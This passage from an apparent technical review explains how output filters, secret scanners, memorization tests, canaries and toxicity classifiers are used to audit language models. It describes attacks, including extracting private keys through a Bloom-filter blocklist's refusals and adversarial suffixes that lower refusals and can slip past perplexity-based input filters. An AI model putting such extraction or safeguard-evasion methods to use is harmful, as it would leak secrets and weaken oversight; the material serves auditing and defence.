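MemFree could also help detect recitation of memorized text if the operator logged every substitution. With a 1% false-positive rate, an original 50-token reply would trigger half a substitution on average, and about 2 in 10,000 such replies would trigger five or more. A model that kept returning to a memorized passage would trigger at least five. However, most replies in the researchers' tests needed fewer than five, even though every prompt came from the training data. Such a log would reveal the most persistent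 recitations but miss many shorter ones, and stock phrases would cause some false alarms.

### Copilot's filter since 2022

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes Copilot's original filter, an option introduced that June to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) announced an alternative that let users allow these suggestions and see which repositories contained the matching code.

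According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot's filter searches an index of all public repositories on GitHub, but not private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes the index every few months. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. If a user has allowed matches and accepts one, Copilot records the web address of the matching code and any license it finds in a log on the user's computer.

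GitHub no longer blocks matching code in its Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks in the background. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent delivers such code even when the customer's policy is set to "Block", but highlights the match in the session log and links to the source.

All this makes Copilot much easier to audit, because an outsider can now get both the text and the filter's result. But in the code editor, Copilot logs matches only for suggestions that the user accepts unchanged, so an auditor can't use the log to count all the model's suggestions. GitHub also hasn't published the exact matching rule, so it is unclear how many of the near-copies from 2022 would get through the filter today.

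A match shows that the code is public, but not that the model memorized it. GitHub suggests testing the feature by asking Copilot for "FizzBuzz", a beginner's exercise that thousands of people have solved in nearly the same way. Any competent programmer's solution would probably match something in the index. Coincidence is much less likely for a long and unusual piece of code, but the model may have copied it from a file the user had open.

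### Scanners for keys and passwords

A filter that searches for known text can't easily protect passwords and access keys, because operators rarely have a list of the secrets in their training data. Instead, they use scanners that look for the typical form of a secret.

Pattern scanners use fixed rules to find secrets in known formats. Many companies issue keys with a set prefix and length, and private key files usually start with a standard header line. These rules produce few false alarms but recognize only the formats they cover.

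Entropy scanners look for strings that seem random. They calculate

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, and a 32-character key with no repeated characters scores 5. A scanner with a threshold of 4.5 would flag the key and ignore the word. It would also ignore every eight-character password, however random, because a string of eight characters can't score above 3. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch those passwords would flag a great deal of ordinary text, and even at 4.5 the scanner would flag harmless strings such as encoded images and long random identifiers.

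As with the phone-number filter, neither kind of scanner can distinguish a memorized key from an invented one. Block logs therefore overstate how many secrets the model has memorized unless someone compares the blocked keys with the training data or asks the companies that issue them whether they are valid. Scanners also miss real secrets in an unexpected form, such as a key split across several lines.

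### Filtering by meaning

Most private facts don't have a recognizable format. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant the date of an appointment and mentions the booking code in a later conversation. A document in the assistant's memory shows that the code belongs to a counseling program at a particular clinic. A scanner would find nothing sensitive in any one of these, but together they reveal that the user is attending counseling, as well as where and when. If the user then asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention all of it.

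Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a benchmark called MemJoin from 288 invented cases of this kind. They ran each case three times with each of six memory systems, and the same language model wrote all 5,184 answers. In 546 of them (10.5%), the model revealed the complete secret although the task didn't require it.

They then passed the answers through a filter, a second language model that judged what each answer disclosed. The filter could keep an answer, delete parts of it or replace it with a refusal. It received the task, the recipient and the allowed types of information, but not the secret itself. After filtering, 5 of the 5,184 answers contained the complete secret, 99% fewer than before.

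The filter also made the assistant somewhat less helpful. In the 204 cases where the task was simply to provide some content, refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3% of answers. The share of those tasks completed fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, which could be chance. Masking personal details in the stored records before the model saw them reduced helpfulness much more. The researchers tested masking on two of the memory systems and on the original conversations. It eliminated complete disclosures, but completion of the same tasks fell from 16–18% to below 4%.

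The 99% figure probably overstates how well such a filter would protect people. An answer counted as a complete disclosure only if it connected the right person to the service, the place and the date. If the filter deleted the date but left the name of the clinic and the reason for the visit, the answer no longer counted. The filter also had an explicit description of what it could allow, which a deployed assistant would often have to guess, and it received 24 answers to each task at once.

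Yang and colleagues could measure both the model's failure rate and the filter's recall because they had the answers from before and after filtering. They would have measured a failure rate of 0.1% from the delivered answers alone.

### When a refusal is evidence

The phone-number example showed that a block can reveal what was in the training data, but a delivered reply can also reveal what wasn't. Suppose a filter blocks every passage in the training set and nothing else. A single reply containing a passage then proves that the passage wasn't in the training set, whatever the model's probabilities were.

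It is harder to draw a conclusion when the passage fails to appear. The filter may have blocked it, but the model may also have had no inclination to write it. Let $q$ be the probability that the model would produce the passage with no filter, and $f$ the probability that the filter wrongly blocks a passage that isn't in the training set. A passage from the training set never appears, and any other passage appears with probability $q(1-f)$. The failure to appear is therefore

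$$L = \frac{1}{1 - q(1-f)}$$

times as likely if the passage was in the training set as if it wasn't.

With $f$ at 1% and a passage that the model would produce 5% of the time, $L$ is about 1.05, so we learn almost nothing from the passage's absence. If the model would produce the passage 99% of the time, $L$ is about 50. An outsider can therefore learn a lot from a missing passage if they can create conditions in which the model would almost certainly have produced it, whether or not the passage was in the training data. This is feasible because modern models are good at following instructions and continuing patterns. If users can turn the filter off, the comparison is even easier, because they can check whether the model produces the passage without the filter.

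Debenedetti and colleagues used Copilot's filter to work out when its training data ended. They chose tqdm, a popular open-source progress-bar tool, because its developers change the code often and every change has a public date. For a sample of these changes, they tested whether Copilot could produce the new code with its filter on. It could for every change after October 2021, but for only a few of the earlier ones. Other OpenAI models of the time had training data that ended in the same month, which supports the result.

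The test shows the age of the list that the filter searches, and only the agreement with those other models suggests that the training data ended at the same time. GitHub now refreshes its index every few months, independently of when it trains a model, so the same test today would reveal the age of the index and very little about the training data.

### Secrets that only the filter knows

Debenedetti and colleagues' experiment with private keys, described earlier, shows how much a filter alone can leak, because the keys were in the blocklist but not in the models' training data. The blocklist was a Bloom filter like MemFree's, and the keys stood in for secrets that a real operator might have left in the training data.

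The method extended the membership test from whole passages to single tokens. An outsider who knows how a key file begins can observe the system's behavior to test whether a particular next token would complete a forbidden sequence. Each test was correct more than 99.9% of the time, but with over 10,000 possible tokens at each position, even a 0.1% error rate could produce ten false leads. The researchers could recognize and abandon a wrong token because it soon led to sequences that were not in the filter.

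The researchers recovered 90.3% of the keys through a model with 125 million parameters and 89.8% through one with 2.7 billion. Larger models usually memorize more, so the larger one should have leaked more keys if the models were the source. The nearly equal rates are consistent with the leak coming entirely from the filter.

For the same reason, training a model with differential privacy doesn't prevent the leak. The technique adds noise during training to limit how much any single document can affect the model, which can keep the model from memorizing a key. However, Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't cover the filter, which blocks a passage if even one training document contains it. The filter can therefore reveal the key even if the model hasn't memorized it.

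The attack took about 340,000 queries on average, so limiting queries would make it slower and easier to notice. An approximate filter, which also blocks text that resembles the training data, would make each answer less certain. Keeping secrets out of the blocklist would remove the leak, which neither of the other measures does.

### Gemini's RECITATION notice

Most chatbots give no reason when a filter stops a reply, but Google's Gemini gives software developers a code. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists the possible codes, including one for sensitive personal information, one for forbidden terms and one called RECITATION, for replies stopped because of "potential recitation". The response can also include a citation that gives the source's title, web address, license and publication date, and marks where the matching passage starts and ends in the reply.

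In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training could make models recite copyrighted books. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with the RECITATION code and the title of a book, such as *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens*, *Twilight* or *The Hunger Games*. The filter lowered some of Gemini's measured scores because the researchers could count only the text they received.

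In this experiment, the notices are strong evidence of memorization. The researchers gave the model summaries of scenes, not the text of the books, so a long matching passage must have come from the model. An auditor could also use the start and end positions to estimate how much the model recited.

A RECITATION notice is much weaker evidence that a model memorized a text when the text was already in the prompt. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Halas described trying to translate articles from their own website with Gemini. Gemini stopped with the RECITATION code and cited that website as the source. Someone replied that there was no way to bypass the check. The notice shows that the filter recognized the articles, but the model could have copied them from the prompt.

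Liu and colleagues also conclude that Google keeps copies of the books in order to detect matches. Google must have something derived from the text and linked to the titles, but it need not be a readable copy, because software can recognize a passage from hashes, as a Bloom filter does. The notices also don't establish that Google trained the model on the same copy that the filter uses.

Google doesn't say which works this filter covers, so when Gemini replies normally about a book, it's unclear whether the model didn't recite the book or the filter doesn't cover it. Some recitations get through. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long passages from books in the output of several deployed chatbots, including Gemini.

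### How much a refusal should explain

Detailed notices help outsiders who cannot see the operator's block log. A rightsholder who sees the title of their book in a RECITATION notice learns something they could otherwise have learned only with the company's cooperation. An auditor can distinguish refusals by the filter from refusals by the model and count recitations that never reached a user. The same notices could also help people who want to find out what is in the training data. How serious this risk is depends mainly on what the filter compares the output with.

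| What the filter searches for | What an outsider can learn from a block |
|---|---|
| All of the training data | Whether a given text was in the training data, including private text |
| An index of public code | That matching code is public, and roughly when the operator last updated the index |
| A selection of published works | That the operator chose to protect a work |
| Patterns, such as the format of a phone number | That the output had that format |

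The case for naming the source is strong for public code and published books, because a detailed notice reveals little that could harm anyone except perhaps the operator, who may not want to give evidence to a rightsholder. It is weaker for personal information, where a citation could lead a stranger to the page that the filter was meant to keep out of the reply.

When a filter searches all of the training data, hiding the reason for a block offers little protection, because Debenedetti and colleagues' attack only requires seeing that an expected piece of text failed to appear. Replacing a specific notice with a vague apology would make the system harder to audit and leave the leak in place. Operators can do more by removing private text from the data the filter searches and using pattern scanners to catch it, since a block by a pattern rule doesn't reveal which secrets were in the training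 data. Some memorized secrets in unusual formats will still get through.

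## Detecting memorization from probabilities

An auditor who can read a model's token probabilities can test for memorization without waiting for the model to output a copied passage. They run the model on a text they already have and check how well it predicts each token. The model generates nothing during this test, so a filter on finished text has nothing to block. The result is hard to interpret because a model can also predict a text well without having memorized it.

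### Perplexity

Auditors usually summarize the probabilities as perplexity, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define for a text of $n$ tokens as

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A lower perplexity means better prediction. If every token has the same probability $p$, the perplexity is $1/p$. The model that gave each correct digit of the sailing club treasurer's phone number a probability of 0.9 therefore has a perplexity of about 1.1 on those digits. A model that treated all ten digits as equally likely would have a perplexity of 10.

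Carlini and colleagues first tried to find memorized text with perplexity alone. They generated 200,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and inspected 100 of the 1,000 with the lowest perplexity. They checked these against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training data, and found memorized text in only 9. In a second set of passages, generated with settings that made the output more varied, they found it in 3 of 100. In a third set, where each passage continued a few words from a web page, they found it in 39 of 100.

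Most of the false alarms were passages that repeated a single phrase. GPT-2 also gave high probabilities to trivial sequences, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Any competent model can predict the next "I love you" after a dozen others, so low perplexity on such a passage doesn't show that it was in the training data.

### Ratio tests

The researchers got better results by comparing the model's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. One version uses a smaller model, which should predict repetitive text about as well but memorize less. Another uses the size of the text after compression by zlib, a common program that shortens files by exploiting repetition. The two ratios are

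$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\log P_{\text{large}}}{\log P_{\text{small}}}, \qquad R_{\text{zlib}} = \frac{\log P_{\text{large}}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the compressed size in bits. A low ratio means that the large model finds the text much easier than the comparison suggests it should. (The passages all had 256 tokens. For texts of different lengths, an auditor would need to divide $Z$ by the length.)

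The invented figures below show how the first ratio separates cases that perplexity confuses.

| Text | Perplexity, large model | Perplexity, small model | $R_{\text{model}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated many times | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary news article | 12 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Memorized private letter | 1.5 | 25 | 0.13 |

Perplexity alone would rank the repeated phrase as the most suspicious text, but the ratio picks out the letter. In the experiment, the zlib ratio raised the share of memorized passages from 9 to 59 in 100, from 3 to 46, and from 39 to 67. Using the smallest version of GPT-2 for comparison worked somewhat less well overall but was better at finding rare material. It found 13 random-looking strings, such as long identifiers, while zlib found only one. A ratio test can still miss a passage if the second model memorized it too, which is a risk for popular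 books.

An output filter would disrupt the first half of this method, because it would block memorized passages before they could be ranked. Ranking would still work on any text the auditor supplied.

Perplexity is also a poor indicator of memorization when the training data contains many copies of a text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), Prashanth, Deng and colleagues studied 64-token sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of openly available models. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly. Among rarer sequences, the memorized ones had clearly lower perplexity than the rest, and the gap was widest for sequences with six copies. Among heavily duplicated sequences, memorized and unmemorized ones had nearly the same perplexity, probably because the model predicts almost all such text well, even passages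 where it would get a word or two wrong.

### The probability of an exact copy

An auditor who wants to know how often a model will copy a passage can calculate it. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, split a training passage $z$ into a beginning of $a$ tokens and an ending of $k$ tokens. They then multiply the probabilities of the ending's tokens:

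$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

The result is the chance that the model, given the beginning, will generate exactly the original ending. The auditor needs to run the model only once, on the complete passage. The probabilities must reflect the product's sampling settings, which can make unlikely tokens rarer or rule them out.

Suppose an ending has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.98. The chance of an exact copy in one sample is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The chance of at least one copy in five samples is $1-(1-0.36)^5$, or about 90%. If a second 50-token ending has a probability of 0.9 per token, the chance per sample is 0.5%, and the user would need almost 450 samples for a 90% chance of a copy. The model is about 70 times as likely to copy the first ending as the second, even though their perplexities are close, at 1.02 and 1.11.

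More generally, the number of samples needed for a probability $p$ of at least one copy is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

Developers' reports usually rely on the cruder exact-match test, in which the model picks its most probable token at every step. Hayes and colleagues show that this test can miss memorized text. In one of their examples, the correct token was the most probable at each of the first 36 positions and the second most probable at the 37th. The test's output diverged from the text there and never returned to it, but random sampling from the model would reproduce the full ending 16% of the time.

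In a test on 10,000 emails from the training data, the usual method extracted 1.3% of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but 9.04% were extractable with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The rates stop rising as attempts increase because the sampling method considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can never produce an ending that contains a less likely token.

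The usual test can also overstate what a casual user will see. On the smaller model, a user would need more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3% of emails had at least an even chance of being copied. The choice of test changed which of two similar models looked riskier. Pythia 1B copied more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under the usual test but fewer under the probabilistic one.

In 1,000 replies to the beginning of the first passage above, a user would receive about 364 exact copies without a filter and none with a filter that blocks every exact copy. The auditor's calculation gives 36% in both cases.

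Constrained decoding is an exception because methods such as MemFree set the probability of a forbidden token to zero. If the operator's software reports probabilities after that step, $p_z$ is zero too, and the auditor has measured the constraint along with the model. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros suggest that software has changed the probabilities. However, limiting the choice to the 40 most likely tokens also produces zeros, so an auditor should ask for the probabilities from before either step.

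### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the same calculation to 200 books and 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one 50-token ending whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

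| Model and book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used in training. A developer could truthfully report that average even though the model contained nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers generated a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from the first few words of its opening chapter.

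Low coverage doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized a book, because the result depends on how much text the auditor supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token beginnings to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. The researchers tested only models that continue a text, not chatbots. Post-training changes the probabilities, so an auditor of a chatbot would need to measure the deployed version.

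### How high is high enough?

Cooper and colleagues counted any ending with a probability of at least 0.1% as extracted. They checked this cutoff on books published after the models were trained and found that nothing came close to it except copyright notices and famous quotations. But a cutoff that is safe for 50-token endings may be far too lenient for shorter ones.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that every claim of memorization needs a matched comparison, in which the auditor runs the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. As an extreme example, a chatbot given a passage and asked to repeat it will usually do so, and someone who tried this only on training data might conclude that the model had memorized everything. When the researchers ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the success rate was the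 same for 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it.

More serious tests can fail in the same way. One earlier method counted a sentence as memorized if a computer search could find a shorter prompt that made the model produce it. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed this test on Llama 2 13B, but so did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

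To set a cutoff, the auditor scores the passage in question and $N$ unseen passages, called controls, then calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}.$$

With 999 controls and an acceptable false-alarm rate of 1%, a passage counts as memorized only if at most nine controls score as high. The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so an auditor who tests 10,000 unmemorized passages should expect about 100 false alarms. The guarantee also requires controls that the model wasn't trained on and that are otherwise similar to the tested passages. Such controls aren't always available. For example, an auditor testing Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories can't get new ones to use as controls and would have to use other mysteries.

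Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the original. The last column below shows the false-alarm rate from the formula above, which adds one to the number of unseen passages that matched.

| Length of ending | Exact matches, seen text | False-alarm rate, from unseen text |
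|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones. An audit without controls would have attributed the entire 7.54% to memorization. The 50-token test found far fewer matches but almost no false ones. The only match among the passages thought to be unseen was in fact in the training data.

These results also mean that a single block in a filter's log is weak evidence of memorization. MemFree blocks runs of ten tokens, and a model can often produce a run that short without having memorized it, even if the matching text was in the training data.

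### Memorized text that no output would show

The 2026 paper also applies matched comparisons to individual books. For each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data, the researchers chose a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the newest *Hunger Games* novel, because the model could have memorized them from other sources. They then used the highest probability of any remaining 50-token ending in the newer book as the cutoff for the older book.

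The cutoffs for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. They are this low because each is the probability of a 50-token sequence. A probability of $10^{-21}$ corresponds to about 0.38 per token, or a perplexity of 2.6, and no ending in the newer books had a higher probability than that. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and essentially none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

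Very little of this text would appear in a reply. A user would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an ending with a probability of $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that a user could generate in a realistic number of attempts.

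An audit that turned off the filter and searched the raw output would therefore still miss most of what the model had memorized of this book. Whether that matters depends on the audit's purpose. Text that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear poses little risk to a user who wants to avoid copied passages, but it may matter more to a rightsholder who wants to know whether the company trained on their book.

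### Completing text removed from the training data

Even a long exact match doesn't always show that a particular document was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

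The researchers searched the data for a random sample of these sequences and found near-copies of all of them. One was a version of the Declaration of Independence that reads "all men (and women) are created equal", which differs from the many other copies by two words. When the researchers instead deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the new models completed only about 1% of the sequences. Most of those were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as Roman numerals in order.

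They also showed that someone could exploit this. They trained existing models on scrambled versions of a recent text, for example with random tokens inserted or capital letters in odd places. Some of the models could then reproduce the original text, even though it shared no long run of tokens with the training data. A developer could therefore pass a check for exact overlap and still have a model that reproduces the text.

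Cooper and colleagues respond that near-copies should count as training data and that these results don't undermine properly calibrated tests. That seems right if the question is whether the model memorized the content. But a publisher can't tell from a high probability whether the developer copied the article from the publisher's own website or from another site that had reposted it. To find that out, the publisher needs text that appears only on its own website.

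### Canaries

A canary is a unique random string that someone adds to training data in order to test for it later. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure, which compares the canary with all the strings that could have taken its place:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible strings, and the rank is the canary's position when the auditor sorts the strings from most to least probable. Because the canary is chosen at random, the strings that weren't chosen serve as perfectly matched controls.

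In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small model. The model ranked this number first among the $10^9$ possible nine-digit numbers, which gives an exposure of $\log_2 10^9 - \log_2 1$, or about 30. At rank 1,000, the exposure would have been about 20. A model that had learned nothing about the number would on average rank it in the middle, for an exposure of about 1.

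The model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0, not 2. Completing the sentence with the most probable digit at each step would therefore not have revealed the canary, although the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants secret codes in data used for further training, similarly finds that comparing probabilities can detect slight memorization when tests of generated text show none.

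Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computing, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure by scoring a sample of the strings and fitting a curve to the results. They used this method on Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails. Even when they planted a canary 10,000 times, its exposure reached only about 10, which put it in the top thousandth of the possible phrases. The model was still very unlikely to suggest it to anyone.

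Canaries work best for developers, who control the training data and can read the probabilities. However, the result of a canary test applies only to text like the canary. For example, a low exposure for a string planted once is weak evidence about whether the model memorized a popular novel with thousands of copies online.

### Copyright traps

Authors and publishers can plant canaries in their own work, much as mapmakers once added fictitious streets to catch people who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested this on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They inserted computer-generated sequences into public-domain books that were then used to train the model, and held back similar sequences as controls. To tell the two groups apart, they used a ratio test with Llama 2 7B as the second model.

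The traps had to be long and repeated many times to be detectable. A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times in a book gave an AUC of 0.748, where 0.5 is chance. With 50 tokens and 100 repetitions, the AUC was only 0.521. Traps to which Llama 2 assigned lower probability were easier to detect. Without traps, two existing methods for detecting whole books did barely better than chance on this model.

An AUC of 0.748 means that a real trap looks more suspicious than a control in about three pairs out of four, which is too weak to prove anything about a single book. A publisher with many articles could do better by planting a different trap in each and averaging the scores. If the scores were independent and roughly normally distributed, averaging over ten traps would raise the AUC to about 0.98.

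A thousand copies of a meaningless passage would ruin a novel, but an online publisher could hide them in parts of a web page that readers don't see. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler picked up a trap hidden this way. A developer could remove such traps by deleting repeated passages from the training data. The researchers considered this unlikely because deleting individual passages takes substantial resources, although developers who know about traps have more reason to do it.

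### When the provider withholds probabilities

Perplexity, ratio tests, exposure and copyright traps all require the probability of a text that the auditor has chosen. If a provider offers only generated text, the auditor can't run any of these tests directly, but can still sample many replies to the same prompt and count how many copy the text. Hayes and colleagues found that, for 250 passages, the frequencies in 1,000 samples matched the calculated probabilities.

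Counting works only for text the model copies fairly often. If 1,000 samples contain no copy, the 95% upper limit on $p_z$ is about 0.3%, which is consistent with almost anything from text that was absent from the training data to text that is memorized but hard to extract. With an output filter on, this limit is invalid because the filter may have blocked copies.

An auditor can sometimes learn more by estimating the probability of one token at a time. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.4. The probability of the whole passage is about $10^{-20}$, so a complete copy will never appear in practice. But if the auditor can supply the correct text up to each position and draw 100 samples of the next token, the 5,000 samples will usually be enough to estimate the passage's probability to within a factor of six. The method fails if the passage contains a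 very unlikely token. A token with a probability of 0.001 would probably not appear in 100 samples, and the estimate for the whole passage would then be zero.

Many chatbots don't let users supply the beginning of a reply, so this method can't be used on them. Where users can do this, an output filter that checks only the new text has little to match in a single token, but one that also checks the surrounding text, as Copilot's does, could block the reply.

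Other statistical tests also work without exact probabilities. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026), Potts explains a test for whether one model derives from another. Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues, including Potts, introduced it in a 2025 paper. Models tend to retain stronger traces of text from late in their training, so if a suspect model gives higher probabilities to examples from later in the original model's training, it probably derives from the original. Probabilities estimated from samples are enough for this test, and a variant needs only text that the suspect model has generated. Since the signal consists of faint traces across many texts, a filter that blocks exact copies should do little to hide it.

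For most of the tests above, a provider would need to reveal only one number per passage, the total log-probability. Competitors would learn much less about the model from this than from the probabilities of every possible next token, so it may be a workable compromise for audits.

### Perplexity as a filter on input

Operators can also use perplexity to screen what users send to a model. Some attacks add a string of apparently random characters, found by computer search, that makes the model less likely to refuse a request. Such strings have very high perplexity, so a filter can reject any prompt above a threshold. Because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, the filter can miss a short string in a long prompt. Checking small sections separately works better.

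This kind of filter doesn't detect harm, because a request for help with a crime, written in ordinary English, has the same low perplexity as a request for a recipe. The filter also wrongly blocks some harmless input, such as unusual code, serial numbers or a language that the scoring model predicts poorly. It can miss unnatural text too, since a phrase repeated a hundred times has very low perplexity.

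Unlike an output filter, an input filter blocks a prompt before the model runs. This leaves auditors no raw output to examine, and they can't tell from the log alone whether the attack would have worked. To find out how the model itself responds to such prompts, they have to resubmit them with the input filter off.

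## Toxicity filters and the scores used to audit them

A filter against insults, threats or hate speech can't just look for known text or a fixed format, because people can be abusive in any words, so operators use classifiers trained on labeled examples. Researchers call the target "toxicity". For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring it was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comment sections. Researchers and AI companies later used it both to make models less toxic and to check whether they had succeeded, so the audits made the same mistakes as the filters.

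### How a toxicity score is made

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. To build a classifier, developers collect online comments, ask several people to rate each one, and train a model to predict the ratings. If three of ten raters call a comment toxic, the training target may be 0.3. The classifier then scores new text between 0 and 1, and users often count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

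The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how toxic the text is. Researchers disagree about whether to read it as a probability. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes Perspective's scores as calibrated, which would mean that about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls them uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalized them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

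The difference matters because few real datasets are half toxic. On Jigsaw's dataset, a score of 0.7 would mean odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of a system's outputs are toxic, the same score means odds of

$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{1}{99} = \frac{7}{297},$$

or a probability of about 2.3%. The rarer toxic text becomes, the less a high score means.

Developers can use such a classifier to discard training documents that score above a threshold, to reject a model's worst-scoring outputs, and to grade the delivered outputs. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate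 outputs and reduce harmful training data.

### An experiment from 2021

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested how well these scores hold up once someone has tried to lower them. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no post-training. They compared three ways to make it less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
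- **Filtering outputs.** The software generated up to four continuations and delivered the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it delivered the one with the lowest score. The researchers used a separate classifier here so that Perspective would not be both filter and judge.
- **Steering.** A method called PPLM adjusted the model's activations during generation to make toxic text less likely.

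They graded the results on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web. For each beginning, the model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens. The middle columns below show the share of beginnings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column shows the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings, which is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

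| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Filtered data and output filter | 8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0.49 |

Because this measure counts the worst of 25 attempts, it understates the improvement in a typical continuation. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, the fall from 87% to 8% would mean that the share of continuations that were toxic fell from about 8% to 0.3%.

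At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per method. On average, their toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that still scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew with stronger methods. After the strongest ones, most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms. They included a description of a Belgian-style beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95.

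Some of the evidence is limited. Only three texts in the human study fell in the highest score range when all three methods were combined. The raters agreed only moderately, partly because they had no instructions on how to treat sarcasm or quotations of abuse. The correlation was also higher with PPLM than with no method, so it didn't fall in every case.
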